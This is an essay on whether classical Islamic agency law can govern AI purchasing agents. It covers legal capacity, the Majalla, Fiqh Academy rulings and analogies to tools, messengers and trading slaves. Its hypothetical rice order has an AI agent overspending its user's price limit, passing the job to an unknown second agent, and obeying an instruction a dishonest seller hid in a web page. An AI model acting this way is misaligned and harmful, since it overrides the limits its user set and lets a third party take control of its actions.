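# Islamic Law of Agency and Partnership Applied to AI Agents

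## Agency in Islamic law and the AI agents it might govern

Wakala is the Islamic contract of agency, in which one person, the principal (muwakkil), authorises another, the agent (wakil), to act in his place, for example to buy a horse, sell a house, collect a debt or argue a lawsuit. Muslim jurists worked out the rules over more than a thousand years, and Islamic banks still rely on them. The rules determine who may serve as an agent, what he may do, whom his agreements bind and who pays when something goes wrong.

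AI agents raise the same questions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as finding goods, negotiating and paying, without needing approval for each step. Classical jurists never considered such software, so an answer from Islamic law has to be reasoned from the cases they did discuss. Knowing how they reasoned and how far they disagreed helps with this.

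### Jurists' law

Fiqh is the law that Muslim jurists derive from the Qur'an and from hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Its rules have authority because qualified jurists reached them by accepted methods and later jurists kept teaching them, not because a legislature enacted them. Fiqh covers subjects from prayer and fasting to marriage, crime and contracts, and it treats agency as a contract.

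Jurists formed schools, each with its own authorities and textbooks. Four survive among Sunni Muslims: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools, named after jurists of the eighth and ninth centuries. The largest Shi'i school is the Twelver or Imami school, which prevails in Iran. Jurists within a school also disagree a great deal. Hanafi doctrine includes the opinions of Abu Hanifa and those of his pupils Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, who often disagreed with him.

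Where no text covers a case, Sunni jurists turn to analogy (qiyas). They identify the ground ('illa) of a ruling that a text does give, and extend the ruling to new cases that share that ground. The Qur'an, for instance, tells believers to stop trading when the call to Friday prayer sounds. Jurists took the ground to be that trade keeps people from the prayer, and extended the ruling to hiring and other business that would do the same. Hanafi jurists also allow a departure from strict analogy (istihsan) where need or settled custom gives a strong enough reason. Twelver jurists reject analogy unless the text itself states the ground, and they count reason among the sources of law.

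An argument that an AI agent resembles a human agent has this same form, and its strength depends on how well it identifies the ground of the ruling it extends. Hanafi jurists let a child who understands buying and selling act as another person's agent. The dispute over legal capacity starts with whether that ruling rests on the child's understanding or on the child's ability to get the job done. If it rests on understanding, it would be hard to extend to software.

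### The Majalla

The most convenient text of Hanafi rules on agency is the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of 1869 to 1876, which put Hanafi commercial law into numbered articles. Its drafting commission explained the project in a report, available in English in Hooper's *Ottoman Civil Code*. The empire had commercial courts and a commercial code, but the code left gaps, and the commission cited pledge, guarantee and agency as examples. Judges in the civil and commercial courts did not know fiqh well enough to fill them. They could not use European law, because the sultan had never promulgated it, and the religious courts followed a different procedure. The commission wanted a book that these judges could easily consult and that left out legal disagreements.

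To remove the disagreements, the commission had to choose between the jurists' opinions. When a merchant sold a heap of grain at a set price per measure, Abu Hanifa held that the sale was valid for only one measure, while his two pupils held that it covered the whole heap. The commission followed the pupils because their view made trade easier. Abu Hanifa also let a party back out of an order for goods still to be made. Abu Yusuf did not allow this if the goods matched the description, and the commission adopted his view because factories were by then building rifles and steamships to order.

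The commission had a theory of such changes that applies to new technology generally. Early jurists thought that a buyer who had inspected one room of a house had seen enough. Later jurists required him to inspect every room. In the commission's view, the underlying rule that a buyer must know enough about what he is buying had stayed the same, but its application changed because builders stopped making all the rooms of a house alike. A jurist who wants to fit AI agents into the old law without rewriting it can argue the same way, but he has to show that only the circumstances have changed.

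The Majalla also opens with ninety-nine general maxims. Under one of them, a judge interprets a contract by what the parties meant, even if their wording suggests otherwise. The commission warned that judges should not decide a case on these maxims alone, without more explicit authority. The warning is useful here because maxims this broad can support almost any conclusion about an AI agent.

The Majalla is a selection from the law of one school, the Hanafi. The commission noted that Maliki and Hanbali jurists let a seller reserve some benefit in the thing he sells, while Hanafis usually treat a sale with that condition as defective. The schools also disagree about agency. Ahmad and Khan (2022), in *The Notion of ‘Wakalah’ in Pre-Modern Islamic Jurisprudence*, report that Hanafi and Maliki jurists accept an agent for all of a person's affairs, with some exceptions, while Shafi'i and Hanbali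 jurists hold such an appointment void. An article of the Majalla is therefore good evidence of Hanafi doctrine but rather weak evidence of what a Shafi'i jurist in Indonesia or a Twelver jurist in Iran would decide.

### The contract of wakala

Hanafi jurists define wakala as putting another person in one's own place for a lawful and known act that the principal has the power to do himself. Article 1449 of the Majalla defines it more briefly as one person empowering another, who then stands in his place. Ahmad and Khan compare these with the other schools' definitions. The Maliki and Shafi'i definitions limit the authority to the principal's lifetime, which distinguishes an agent from the executor of a will. The Hanbali definition includes the legal competence of both parties. AAOIFI, the body in Bahrain that writes standards for Islamic banks, has a modern definition in which one "party"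 delegates another, a term that can clearly include companies. English lawyers similarly define agency by the agent's ability to change the principal's legal position towards outsiders.

The older definitions of agency all refer to persons, but this is weak evidence about software because the jurists who wrote them had no other kind of agent to exclude. The Hanbali requirement of competence is a more serious obstacle, because it would exclude an AI agent even if "person" were replaced with a broader word.

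Jurists support the lawfulness of agency with a verse of the Qur'an (18:19) about sleepers who wake hungry in a cave after a very long time. They tell each other to "send one of you with this your silver coin unto the city" to find the purest food and bring some back. The commentator al-Qurtubi read the verse as proof that a person may appoint an agent. The envoy buys food with the principals' money and has to judge for himself which is purest, so the agent has discretion in the oldest example.

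Jurists also cite a hadith in which the Prophet told his companion Jabir ibn Abdullah, who was about to leave for the oasis of Khaybar, to collect fifteen wasqs, a measure of produce, from the Prophet's agent there. The Prophet also sent out collectors of zakat, the alms tax, and jurists treat them as his agents. All the schools agree that agency contracts are lawful. They reason that people need help because they cannot do everything themselves or because somebody else is better at it. This reasoning applies as well to a shop owner who hands his purchasing to software as to one who sends his nephew. But it explains only why jurists allow agency, not whom they will accept as an agent.

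Most jurists count four elements of the contract. The first is its form, meaning offer and acceptance. The parties may use speech or writing, and conduct can also suffice. Someone who hears the request and starts the job has accepted it.

The principal must be able to do the act himself. A young child without understanding cannot sell his own property, so he cannot appoint someone else to sell it. This requirement is seldom a problem for AI agents, since the user is normally an adult who could have placed the order personally.

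The agent must understand the transaction. Article 1458 of the Majalla requires the agent to have a sound mind and discernment (tamyiz), the ability to understand what a transaction is and does. The agent need not have reached puberty. Jurists and legal scholars disagree about whether an AI system can meet any version of this condition.

Finally, the subject matter is the act that the principal delegates. The agent must know what the act is, and the act must be lawful, which rules out lending at interest and trading in forbidden goods. It must also be something one person can do for another, so a principal cannot appoint an agent to pray, fast or swear an oath for him.

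Ahmad and Khan distinguish two relationships in agency. The first is between the principal and the agent, the two parties to the agency contract, under the terms they agreed. The second is between the principal and the third party with whom the agent deals. It arises when the agent concludes the bargain and, as Ahmad and Khan describe it, steps out of it. In Hanafi law the agent does not always step out, because a seller can demand the price from an agent who buys in his own name.

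Islamic banks still could not do their daily business without wakala, according to Ahmad and Khan. In one common product, murabaha, the bank buys goods that a customer wants and resells them to him at a markup, and it often appoints that same customer as its agent for the purchase. AAOIFI prefers an outside agent but permits the customer. Critics object that the customer then acts on both sides of the deal, and that some of these transactions become mere paperwork for avoiding the ban on interest. Modern jurists do extend the contract to new kinds of business, though other jurists object when they think the extension goes too far.

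### AI agents and an order for rice

An AI agent starts from a goal in everyday language and works out the steps, whereas an ordinary program, such as one that pays the rent on the first of each month, follows a fixed instruction. The agent can search suppliers' websites, compare offers, correspond with sellers and fill in the order, and it can pay if the user has connected a card or an account. It makes choices that the user did not foresee and may never look at. It can also misread a page or act on a seller's false claim. The provider is the company that builds or operates the agent.

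A shop owner might tell an AI agent to buy 100 kilograms of rice for at most 400 dinars. The same order to a human agent would be definite enough under the Majalla. Article 1477 requires the principal to state either the quantity or the price of goods sold by quantity, and the shop owner has stated both. He has not said which sort of rice he wants, so under article 1474 the agent may buy any sort on sale in the market.

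If the AI agent buys 100 kilograms of rice for 380 dinars and the sacks arrive dry and on time, no dispute arises. But it might pay 430 dinars, buy only 50 kilograms because the seller had no more, or send the money to a seller who then disappears. The rice might spoil in a warehouse before the shop owner collects it, or the AI agent might pass the job to a second AI agent that the shop owner has never heard of. Because the software owns nothing, the loss in each case has to fall on the shop owner, the seller or the provider.

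The provider of an AI agent has no obvious counterpart in classical agency law. A merchant who sent a friend to market dealt only with the friend, whereas an AI agent's provider builds it, keeps it running and reserves the power to change its behavior overnight. Any attempt to apply wakala to AI agents has to account for the provider, either within the contract or under some other basis of liability.

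### What the International Islamic Fiqh Academy has decided

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of Muslim states, and brings together jurists of different schools to rule on new questions. Jurists and banks take its resolutions seriously, although the resolutions do not bind courts as statutes do. The Academy's council considered AI at its 26th session, in Doha on 4–8 May 2025. The Academy's *Academy News Issue N56* (2025) reports that over 230 scholars and experts from more than sixty countries attended.

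The outcome was the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The council held that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes of the AI must be lawful.
- It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
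- It must not threaten individual, social or national security.
- Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The council also recommended specialised symposiums on AI, and a study of whether the law may grant AI legal personality.

The council did not rule on agency. Permission to use a thing is a separate question from responsibility for what it does, so the shop owner could meet all six conditions and still not know whether he must accept rice at 430 dinars. The condition about honesty and documentation comes closest to helping him. A jurist could argue from it, though the council did not, that the AI agent should tell the seller it is software and that somebody should keep a record of the order and its limits.

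The Academy has since met again, in the Malaysian city of Putrajaya, from 30 November to 3 December 2026. AI was again on the agenda, as Ali (2026) reported in *مفتي الجمهورية يشارك فى صياغة قرارات مجمع الفقه الإسلامي الدولي بماليزيا* for the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, and the session had 139 research papers before it on seven subjects. At the close, the Academy presented its resolutions and read out a Putrajaya Declaration. Ali's (2026) account of the closing session, *مفتي الجمهورية يشهد ختام مؤتمر مجمع الفقه الإسلامي بماليزيا*, mentions no ruling on agency or legal personality, so for now Resolution 258 is the best guide to the Academy's position.

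The papers behind that resolution went further than the council. *Kerangka Fiqh Bagi Kecerdasan Buatan Dalam Islam*, by Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, reviews 33 of the papers that scholars presented at Doha. Most of the scholars refused to recognise AI as a legal subject because it lacks legal capacity (ahliyya), and they kept responsibility with human beings. The council asked for a study instead of adopting that view, perhaps because it thought the question needed more work. A jurist who agrees with the majority still has to decide what the shop owner did, in law, when he typed his order, and whether rice bought in this way belongs to him.

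## Legal capacity: whether an AI system can be an agent

Legal capacity (ahliyya) is fitness in law to hold rights and duties, and to perform acts that have legal effect. The main argument against treating an AI system as an agent is that it lacks the capacity an agent needs:

1. An agent must have a sound mind and discernment, as article 1458 of the Majalla requires.
2. An AI system has neither reason ('aql) nor discernment in the legal sense.
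3. An AI system therefore cannot be an agent.

If this is right, the shop owner who told an AI agent to buy rice did not appoint an agent, even if he thought he had. Sartawi, of An-Najah National University, notes in *The Legal Problematics of the Term Smart Agent* (2025) that the Majalla is still the general civil code in the West Bank, so this is a question of current law there. Sartawi accepts the conclusion, as do most others who have written on the subject, but for different reasons. A new statute could remove some of those reasons, but others would exclude software permanently.

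### Capacity and dhimma

Jurists distinguish two kinds of capacity. Capacity to hold (ahliyyat al-wujub) is fitness to have rights and owe duties. Capacity to act (ahliyyat al-ada') is fitness to create them by one's own words, for example by making a contract. A baby who inherits a house owns it but cannot sell it.

Capacity to hold comes with human life, so even infants and the insane have it. A fetus has it in part, since it can inherit or benefit from a will but cannot receive a gift, as Sitiris and Busari explain in *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective* (2024). Capacity to act develops with the mind. A child has none until he reaches discernment, which jurists usually place at age seven. He then has partial capacity until puberty, and full capacity as a sane adult.

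Debts and obligations rest in a person's dhimma. The jurist Ali al-Khafif, whom Sartawi follows, defined it as a notional attribute that makes a human being fit to have rights and owe duties. It resembles an account that opens at birth and exists even when empty. A penniless man who breaks his neighbor's window owes the price of the window, and the debt stays in his dhimma until he can pay. Nobody has the capacity for rights and duties without a dhimma, so al-Khafif treated that capacity as proof that the dhimma exists.

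Under this scheme, an AI agent has no dhimma because it is not alive, so a seller has nobody to claim against. Sitiris and Busari find that AI robots fit none of the stages of human capacity from infancy to maturity. Sartawi reaches the same result from the division in modern civil codes between persons, who can own property, sue and be sued, and things, which can only be the object of somebody else's rights. In Sartawi's view, software is a thing, so it can be neither principal nor agent, since both parties to an agency contract have to be persons.

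Lacking a dhimma and lacking discernment are separate obstacles, so resolving one may not resolve the other. A baby has a dhimma but no discernment, while a very capable AI agent might conceivably have discernment without a dhimma.

### The discerning child

Under article 1458, a discerning child may be an agent even if he has no permission to trade on his own account, although the rights of the contract attach to his principal. For example, a ten-year-old who needs his guardian's approval to buy himself a horse can buy one for a neighbor without it. Hanafi law thus requires less of an agent than of someone who trades with his own money. Whether software could meet the requirement of discernment depends on why jurists imposed it.

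Hanafi law's limits on who can be an agent cannot be explained by a need for someone who is liable under the contract. An agent who buys in his own name normally owes the price, but a child can be a valid agent without owing it.

Sartawi explains that liability to compensate attaches to the dhimma and does not depend on reason, so even a child without discernment owes compensation for what he destroys. Sitiris and Busari write that the guardian might have to pay instead. Article 916 of the Majalla supports Sartawi, since under it the money comes from the child's own property and the guardian is not liable. A principal whose child agent destroys the goods can therefore claim against the child, at least in theory. The comparison does not extend to an AI agent, which owns nothing from which to pay.

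An AI system may also be unable to be an agent because wakala is a contract, which the agent has to accept. Sartawi asks whether an AI system's will was present when the supposed contract of agency was formed. A human agent can accept by starting the job, because he could have refused it. An AI agent also starts the job, but it runs on command, so it is doubtful that it has agreed to anything. Sartawi reports that supporters of AI agency would infer an apparent agency from the user's decision to contract through the software, but that decision establishes only the user's consent. This objection is probably not the strongest one, though, because an agent's consent matters mainly to protect him from duties he never took on, and an AI agent has no money or time of its own to protect.

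The best-supported reason is that the agent has to understand the bargain. The Hanafi jurist al-Zayla'i, whom Sartawi quotes, reasoned that the agent himself makes the contract. Contracts are made through speech, and an agent's speech is valid because he is a human being of sound mind, so he must have discernment. A messenger does not need discernment because he only repeats what he has heard, and even a child under seven may carry an offer to a seller. Jurists required discernment of the person who settles the terms, and an AI agent that compares five suppliers and chooses one is doing that kind of work.

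Al-Zayla'i mentioned both humanity and a sound mind. If humanity is a requirement in itself, software can never qualify as an agent. But he may have written "human being" only because he knew of no other rational speakers, in which case the answer depends on whether software can have discernment.

### Functional discernment

The Majalla describes discernment in commercial terms. Under article 943, a child lacks it if he does not know that a seller gives up ownership and a buyer acquires it, or if he cannot recognise a gross swindle, such as a loss of five in ten. A current AI agent can explain the effect of a sale and will usually notice a price double the market rate. It might therefore have what could be called functional discernment, meaning that it reliably does what a discerning child can do, which is enough for agency.

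The theory of analogy gives this idea some support. Jurists require the ground of a ruling to be observable, because a judge cannot apply a rule that depends on a hidden fact. A judge cannot see into a child's mind, for example, so he has to go by how the child talks and trades. The supporters of legal personality whom Sartawi describes argue similarly that life and the ability to decide independently and logically make a human being a legal person, and that the ability to decide matters more.

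Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, hold that only humans have reason and discernment. They argue that an AI system, however well it processes data, has no consciousness or morality and is not a mukallaf, a person bound by religious duties. Requiring an agent to be a mukallaf would exclude too much, because article 1458 accepts a child as an agent, and a child is not a mukallaf before puberty. A jurist could answer that a child will grow into a mukallaf and software will not. But this amounts to requiring that the agent be human, which makes discernment irrelevant to the argument.

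Sitiris and Busari object that an AI robot's reasoning and choices all come from human programming. Sartawi reports a similar argument, that any awareness the software has is borrowed from its programmer and user. Neither argument is very convincing, since a child also learns from adults what a fair price is. Sartawi himself distinguishes an older generation of programs, which follow their instructions, from a newer one, which learns from experience and can alter its instructions. The newer programs may make contracts that neither programmer nor user expected, and attributing the choice to the programmer explains little about such contracts.

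*Legal Capacity of the Intelligent Facilitator and its Impact on Responsibility* (2021), a paper from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, raises the more serious objection that a program is unconscious and undiscerning, however intelligent, independent and expert it may be. Discernment ordinarily means understanding. The questions in article 943 test whether a child understands, but a program might answer them all correctly without understanding anything.

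Whether functional discernment is enough depends again on the purpose of the rule. Good performance should be enough if jurists required discernment only to protect the principal from bad bargains, but it is irrelevant if they required discernment because a contract needs a mind behind the words. Al-Zayla'i's explanation favors the second reading, so the argument from functional discernment is possible but conflicts with the classical account of why agents need discernment.

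Functional discernment is also harder to establish in an AI agent than in a child. A child who can tell a fair price from a swindle in one shop can generally do so in the next, but an AI agent may explain the law of sale correctly and then obey an instruction that a dishonest seller has hidden in a web page. A jurist who accepted functional discernment would therefore have to test for much more than article 943 requires.

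Saparwadi and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the agent's work from the agent's capacity. They compare the AI system to a slave whose master permitted him to trade, and describe it as a non-human instrument that works under a restricted mandate, with liability on the principal. This gives the shop owner a usable result. But even a restricted agency needs an agent, and there is none if the AI system is only an instrument.

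### Consent, and the word "agent"

Even if the software is not treated as an agent, a contract still requires agreement between the buyer and the seller. In his doctoral thesis on Saudi Arabia, *The Legal Enforceability of Contracts made by Electronic Agents under Islamic Law*, Almajid (2010) argued that the users of such software never communicate an offer and an acceptance to each other, so they do not consent to the contract. He added that the software could not meet the requirements of agency, and that the dhimma is an ethical concept meant for human beings. He concluded that these contracts were unenforceable under Islamic law. He feared that this result would hold back electronic trade in the kingdom, and he wanted jurists to rethink the old concepts in the public interest (maslaha).

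Saudi legislation had already taken the opposite course. The electronic transactions law of 2007, which Sartawi quotes, allows automated systems to contract with each other as representing the parties, and the contract is valid even though no human takes a direct part in making it. Sartawi finds nothing in the statute that treats the systems as agents, apart from the word "representing", which might suggest agency. A Saudi trader can rely on this law, but it does not settle Almajid's question, which was about Islamic doctrine.

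Sartawi has a fairly good reply on the doctrine. Jurists accept consent in writing, by gesture or by conduct, and sometimes infer it from silence between parties who have dealt with each other before. In a mudaraba, a partnership in which one side supplies capital and the other manages it, the investor can let the manager trade without approving each purchase, so a person can be bound by a sale he doesn't know about.

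But the mudaraba has a human manager who understands each purchase and agrees to it at the time. If an AI agent has no discernment, it cannot agree to the sale, so the user's own consent must cover it. The shop owner's order plausibly covers 100 kilograms of rice at 380 dinars. It is much harder to argue that he consented to 430 dinars, since he had set a limit of 400. Saparwadi and colleagues ask whether consent still holds when an AI system acts in ways its user could not have predicted, and Sartawi has the same doubt about programs that rewrite their own instructions.

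Al-Rifai (2025), in *Concluding Contracts Using Robots and Smart Agents*, applies the ordinary conditions of contract to a marriage concluded through a robot. He lists capacity, authority and free consent among the conditions the parties must meet, and holds the marriage valid because all its elements and conditions are present. This makes sense if the parties are the people who wish to marry and the robot only helps them do so. Unlike the shop owner, who may not know which supplier his AI agent has chosen, they know whom they are marrying.

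Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent". The Qatari paper uses "intelligent agent" in its text because other researchers do, but "facilitator" in its title because "agent" assumes that software can be one. Sartawi traces the term "agent" to programmers and businesses who noticed that the software does an agent's job and did not consider the legal consequences. He points out that Arab statutes generally use "electronic intermediary" or "electronic means" instead. Some scholars think the legislators wanted to keep the rules of agency from applying. Others think they chose "intermediary" because it can include an agent and leaves room for later developments.

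Sartawi worries that a court might take the label "agent" literally, find that the software has no legal capacity, and hold the contract void. Under the civil codes he discusses, a void contract has no effect and nobody can ratify it later. He thinks the public interest requires courts to uphold these contracts because so much trade already runs through such programs, and he would treat the software as a means of conveying the user's will.

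In *Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil*, the Malaysian authors Harman, Zainal and colleagues (2025) are more willing to use the language of agency. They allow an AI system an agency-like role in Islamic finance if humans supervise it, its algorithms are open to inspection and the institution that deploys it takes full responsibility. They also want qualified scholars to audit it periodically. Their main example is Wahed Invest, an online investment service whose software selects religiously acceptable investments for customers.

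They agree that AI lacks capacity and in places describe the "digital wakil" as a smart tool, but their conclusion permits AI to act as a wakil. Their example does not depend on that conclusion, because the investment company can be the customer's agent in the ordinary way and use software to do the work. The shop owner using an AI agent has no such company to act as his agent unless the provider agrees to do so.

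### Legal personality

A legislature could try to remove the obstacle by making AI agents legal persons. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has recommended a study of the question. Modern codes already recognise legal persons that are not human. The Jordanian civil code, which draws largely on Islamic law, recognises companies, associations and the waqf, an endowment whose property serves a religious or charitable purpose. Each has its own dhimma, can go to court and must have a representative to express its will.

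According to al-Khafif, Hanafi jurists confined the dhimma to living human beings and denied it to a mosque, a school, a waqf and the public treasury, although elsewhere in their books they gave these institutions rights. The other schools accepted that an institution could have a dhimma, and the drafters in Jordan followed them. A jurist therefore cannot reject a dhimma for AI simply because software is not alive.

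The European Parliament publicised the idea in 2017, when it recommended considering an electronic personality for the most sophisticated robots. In the same year Ahmad Qasim Faraj, whose study al-Rifai summarises, examined a proposal that a smart agent should acquire legal personality and a dhimma when its name is entered in an official register. A dhimma without assets would be of little use to an unpaid seller, so such a scheme also needs a funded account or an insurance policy.

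Supporters argue that software has a better claim to personality than a company, which cannot think or act without people. Opponents reply that a company works because of its people. According to Sartawi, they also object that the proposal credits software with human qualities but would apply the rules for companies to it. Almazrouei, Samudin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of United Arab Emirates law in *The Legal Nature of Artificial Intelligence and Related Sharia Rulings*. They note that the legislature may create new kinds of legal person out of groups of people or property, but argue that AI systems have neither will nor dhimma and that the existing compensation rules can deal with the damage without a new legal person.

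The objection that humans run a company is especially strong for agency. A company can serve as an agent because employees with sound minds make its contracts, and a waqf acts through its administrator. These precedents show that the law can create a dhimma without a living body, but they don't support finding discernment without a human being. A registered AI agent with money in its account could pay for the rice, but a judge applying article 1458 would still have to find somebody who understood the purchase. If the law appointed a human administrator to supply that understanding, the administrator would be doing the agent's job. A statute could drop the requirement, but the AI agent's authority would then come from the statute, not the classical contract.

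Some supporters of legal personality for AI suggest a dependent form modelled on a minor's, since a discerning minor can be an agent. Sartawi answers that this confuses personality with capacity to act. A minor is a full legal person from birth, even before he has any discernment, but he temporarily lacks the ability to make binding contracts.

Registering AI systems would also be difficult, because a program can copy itself, move between countries and change so much that its entry in the register no longer describes it. Supporters of registration call these administrative problems that a treaty could solve if necessary. They are partly right, since company registrars already record changes of director and address. But a company does not run as a thousand copies at once, and someone would have to decide whether a program's copies share one account.

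It is also unclear whose interests the new legal person would have. A company has interests distinct from those of its shareholders, whereas an AI agent works for its user. Its separate dhimma might mostly protect the user and the provider from claims, a danger that Sartawi also mentions. Suppose an AI agent with 2,000 dinars in its account mistakenly orders rice worth 20,000 for the shop owner. If only the AI agent is liable, the seller recovers a tenth of the price, and the shop owner, who would have kept the profit from a good bargain, pays nothing. Compulsory insurance would help the seller, but as Sartawi observes, people insure cars without making them legal persons.

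Sitiris and Busari are the most favorable of these Islamic scholars to legal personality for AI. They find that AI lacks the traits of a natural person but could have an artificial personality, relying on the maxim that everything is permissible unless a text clearly forbids it. But permission to use a thing does not make it a person, and Saparwadi and colleagues criticize their argument for relying on public interest without a firm basis in legal method. Sitiris and Busari also make the owner or operator pay for any damage the AI causes, so its artificial personality would have little practical effect.

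Sitiris and Busari would also consider extending interdiction (hajr), a legal restriction on a person's dealings, to AI, and this suggestion may be more useful. Hanafi jurists allowed the authorities to ban an irresponsible mufti, an ignorant doctor and a bankrupt who hires out services he cannot provide, because each endangers the public. A regulator could keep an unreliable AI agent out of medicine or finance on the same ground, without first deciding whether it is a person.

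## Tool, messenger, authorised slave or animal: other ways to classify an AI agent

If an AI agent lacks the capacity to be an agent in law, a judge still has to decide how to classify what a shop owner did when he sent it to buy rice. Classical Islamic law also had rules for a man who wrote a letter, sent a messenger, let his slave trade or lost control of his camel. The choice of comparison matters because each allocates the loss differently when the AI agent pays 430 dinars despite a limit of 400.

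### The tool

In the simplest theory, the AI agent is a tool. A person who uses a tool does the act himself, so the shop owner has made the contract just as if he had written to the seller. Jurists accept a letter from an absent person in place of his spoken words, and Saparwadi and colleagues extend that maxim to program code. The Iranian scholars Seyyed Hoseini and Pooryoosofizade (2026) write in *Explanation of the smart slave theory in artificial intelligence contracts* that many jurists favor the tool theory, but both scholars reject it.

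The theory seems to suit Hanafi law best. Hanafi jurists treat offer and acceptance as the only essential element of a contract, so Saparwadi and colleagues suggest that the code could be the final form of an offer that a human made earlier. Most other jurists also count the parties as essential, and software cannot be a party when it closes the deal. However, Hanafi law still requires parties with discernment as a condition of the contract, which reduces this advantage.

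A program that pays the rent on the first of each month is a tool in this sense, since the user specifies the landlord, the sum and the date. In the order for rice, however, the shop owner set the quantity and a maximum price, but the software chose the seller and the actual price. Defenders of the tool theory can reply that he intended in advance to accept any offer that met his terms. But a valid sale also requires both parties to know the price, because jurists forbid serious uncertainty (gharar) in contracts. A human agent knows the price when he agrees to it, whereas under the tool theory the shop owner is the only person on the buyer's side, and he learns the price after the sale is made.

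Arab lawyers had doubts about the theory well before the current AI agents. In a 2020 article on Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, summarised by Al-Rifai, Ahmad Mustafa al-Dabbousi asked whether a smart agent is merely a means of communication. Al-Dabbousi recommended that both countries give such an agent a legal personality separate from its user's when it makes contracts on a blockchain, a shared electronic ledger.

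Saparwadi and colleagues also cite Qur'an 2:282 in support, which tells a guardian to dictate the terms of a debt for a debtor who cannot do so himself. They compare the AI system to this kind of help, but the comparison seems backwards. In the verse a competent guardian acts for an incompetent debtor, whereas the shop owner is competent and his software, by their own account, lacks the faculty of reason.

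The tool theory makes the user responsible for nearly everything. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took this approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. As Saparwadi and colleagues explain it, the parties may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can ask who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. In the rice example, that is probably the shop owner, although the provider controls many of the settings.

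So the shop owner probably must accept the rice at 430 dinars. He typed the limit of 400 into his own tool, and the seller could not have known about it. This approach is simple and good for sellers, but it means the owner cannot enforce his limit against them.

### The messenger

A messenger carries one person's words to another. Under article 1462 of the Majalla, the rights of the contract belong to the sender, not the messenger, so the seller claims the price from the sender alone. Al-Rifai notes that jurists accept offers and acceptances by message as well as in speech and writing. A messenger needs no discernment, so the category is attractive for software.

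Article 1464 applies the rule to money. Suppose a debtor owes 380 dinars and the coins disappear while a messenger is carrying them to the creditor. Whoever sent the messenger bears the loss, so the debtor still owes the debt if he sent the messenger, but owes nothing more if the creditor sent the messenger to collect. By the same reasoning, the shop owner would still owe the seller if a payment was lost in his own software, but not if it was lost in the seller's.

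An AI agent that settles the terms itself is more than a messenger. An agent would count as a messenger if it showed the offer to the shop owner and sent it only after he approved, because he would then be choosing the seller and the price. A user who wants to rely on this classification has to give up some of the agent's convenience.

The messenger theory also treats mistakes differently from the tool theory. If the sender said 400 and the messenger announced 430, the sender can argue that he never made that offer. Under the tool theory, he is like a man who writes the wrong figure in his own letter, and he has a weaker excuse because nobody else changed it. The messenger theory therefore leaves more risk with the seller, who would be wise to confirm a large order with the buyer before shipping.

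### The authorised slave in classical law

An authorised slave ('abd ma'dhun) was a slave whose master had permitted him to trade. He chose his suppliers, bargained with strangers and bought on credit, so he is probably the closest classical figure to an AI agent. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *BARDA and BARDA-DĀRI vi. Regulations Governing Slavery in Islamic Jurisprudence* calls his legal position hybrid and even contradictory, since the slave was both property and a person with some rights.

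The schools disagreed about what the permission was. Hanafi jurists regarded it as lifting a bar (hajr), not as delegating authority. In the Hidaya, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, al-Marghinani reasoned that a slave has the capacity to trade because he keeps his mind and his speech. The law bars him only because his debts would fall on his master's property. Once the master waives this protection, the slave trades by his own capacity. The manual's order reflects this theory. In the 1791 English translation, *The Hedaya, or Guide*, the book on licensed slaves directly follows the book on inhibition, the translator's word for the bar. Shafi'i jurists thought that the slave's authority came from his master, which made the permission much more like an agency.

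This disagreement determined whether a master could limit his slave's permission to trade. In Shafi'i law, a slave permitted to trade in cloth could trade only in cloth. In Hanafi law, he could trade in everything, and al-Marghinani added that a permission given for one day or one month lasted until the master withdrew it.

Hanafi jurists distinguished trading from errands. A master who sent his slave to buy a particular item, such as food for the household, did not thereby permit him to trade. The shop owner's single order for rice looks more like an errand, so the Hanafi rules on authorised slaves might not apply to it. They would be more relevant if he told the AI agent to run the shop's purchasing for a year.

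The permission covered commerce and little else. The slave could buy, sell and deal in pledges, but he could not marry or make gifts beyond a little food or hospitality. To withdraw the permission, the master had to make this known in the market, because sellers who knew the slave would otherwise have kept giving him credit.

Under Hanafi law, creditors could claim the slave's earnings and the slave himself. If he could not pay, they could have him sold and share the price in proportion to what each was owed, unless the master chose to pay the debts and keep him. Suppose a slave worth 400 dinars held goods worth 100, and owed 800 dinars to one seller and 200 to another. The first seller would get 400 and the second 100. They could claim the other 500 from the slave if he was ever freed, but not from the master, whose loss was limited to the slave and the goods.

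*Musannaf Ibn Abi Shaybah*, a ninth-century collection of early reports, attributes this limit to Ibrahim al-Nakha'i, a jurist of Kufa whose teaching influenced the Hanafis. In his view, the master of an insolvent trading slave may sell him and divide the price among the creditors, and owes nothing beyond that price. Later Hanafi jurists held that a master who freed an indebted slave owed the creditors the slave's value, because he had deprived them of the chance to sell him.

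In the standard Shafi'i manual *Minhaj al-talibin*, al-Nawawi held that creditors could collect trading debts only from the trading stock and the slave's earnings, not from the slave's person or the master's dhimma. Encyclopaedia Iranica's summary of the Shafi'i position, that the master took all the slave's earnings and was responsible for his debts, is therefore probably too broad.

In Twelver Shi'i reports, the master's liability depends more on what he had permitted. In one on the hadith website Thaqalayn, the imam Muhammad al-Baqir holds the master liable if he allowed the slave to borrow. If he allowed only trade, the master owes nothing and the slave works off the debt. In another report on Thaqalayn, the imam Ja'far al-Sadiq told the master of a bankrupt slave, who was worth less than he owed, that the master would be liable for the debt if he sold the slave but not if he freed him.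 This is nearly the opposite of the Hanafi rule. According to a report in Thaqalayn's *A Slave Does Business Who Becomes Indebted*, if the master has died and the slave and his goods do not cover the debts, the creditors can claim the rest from the heirs, provided the master left anything else.

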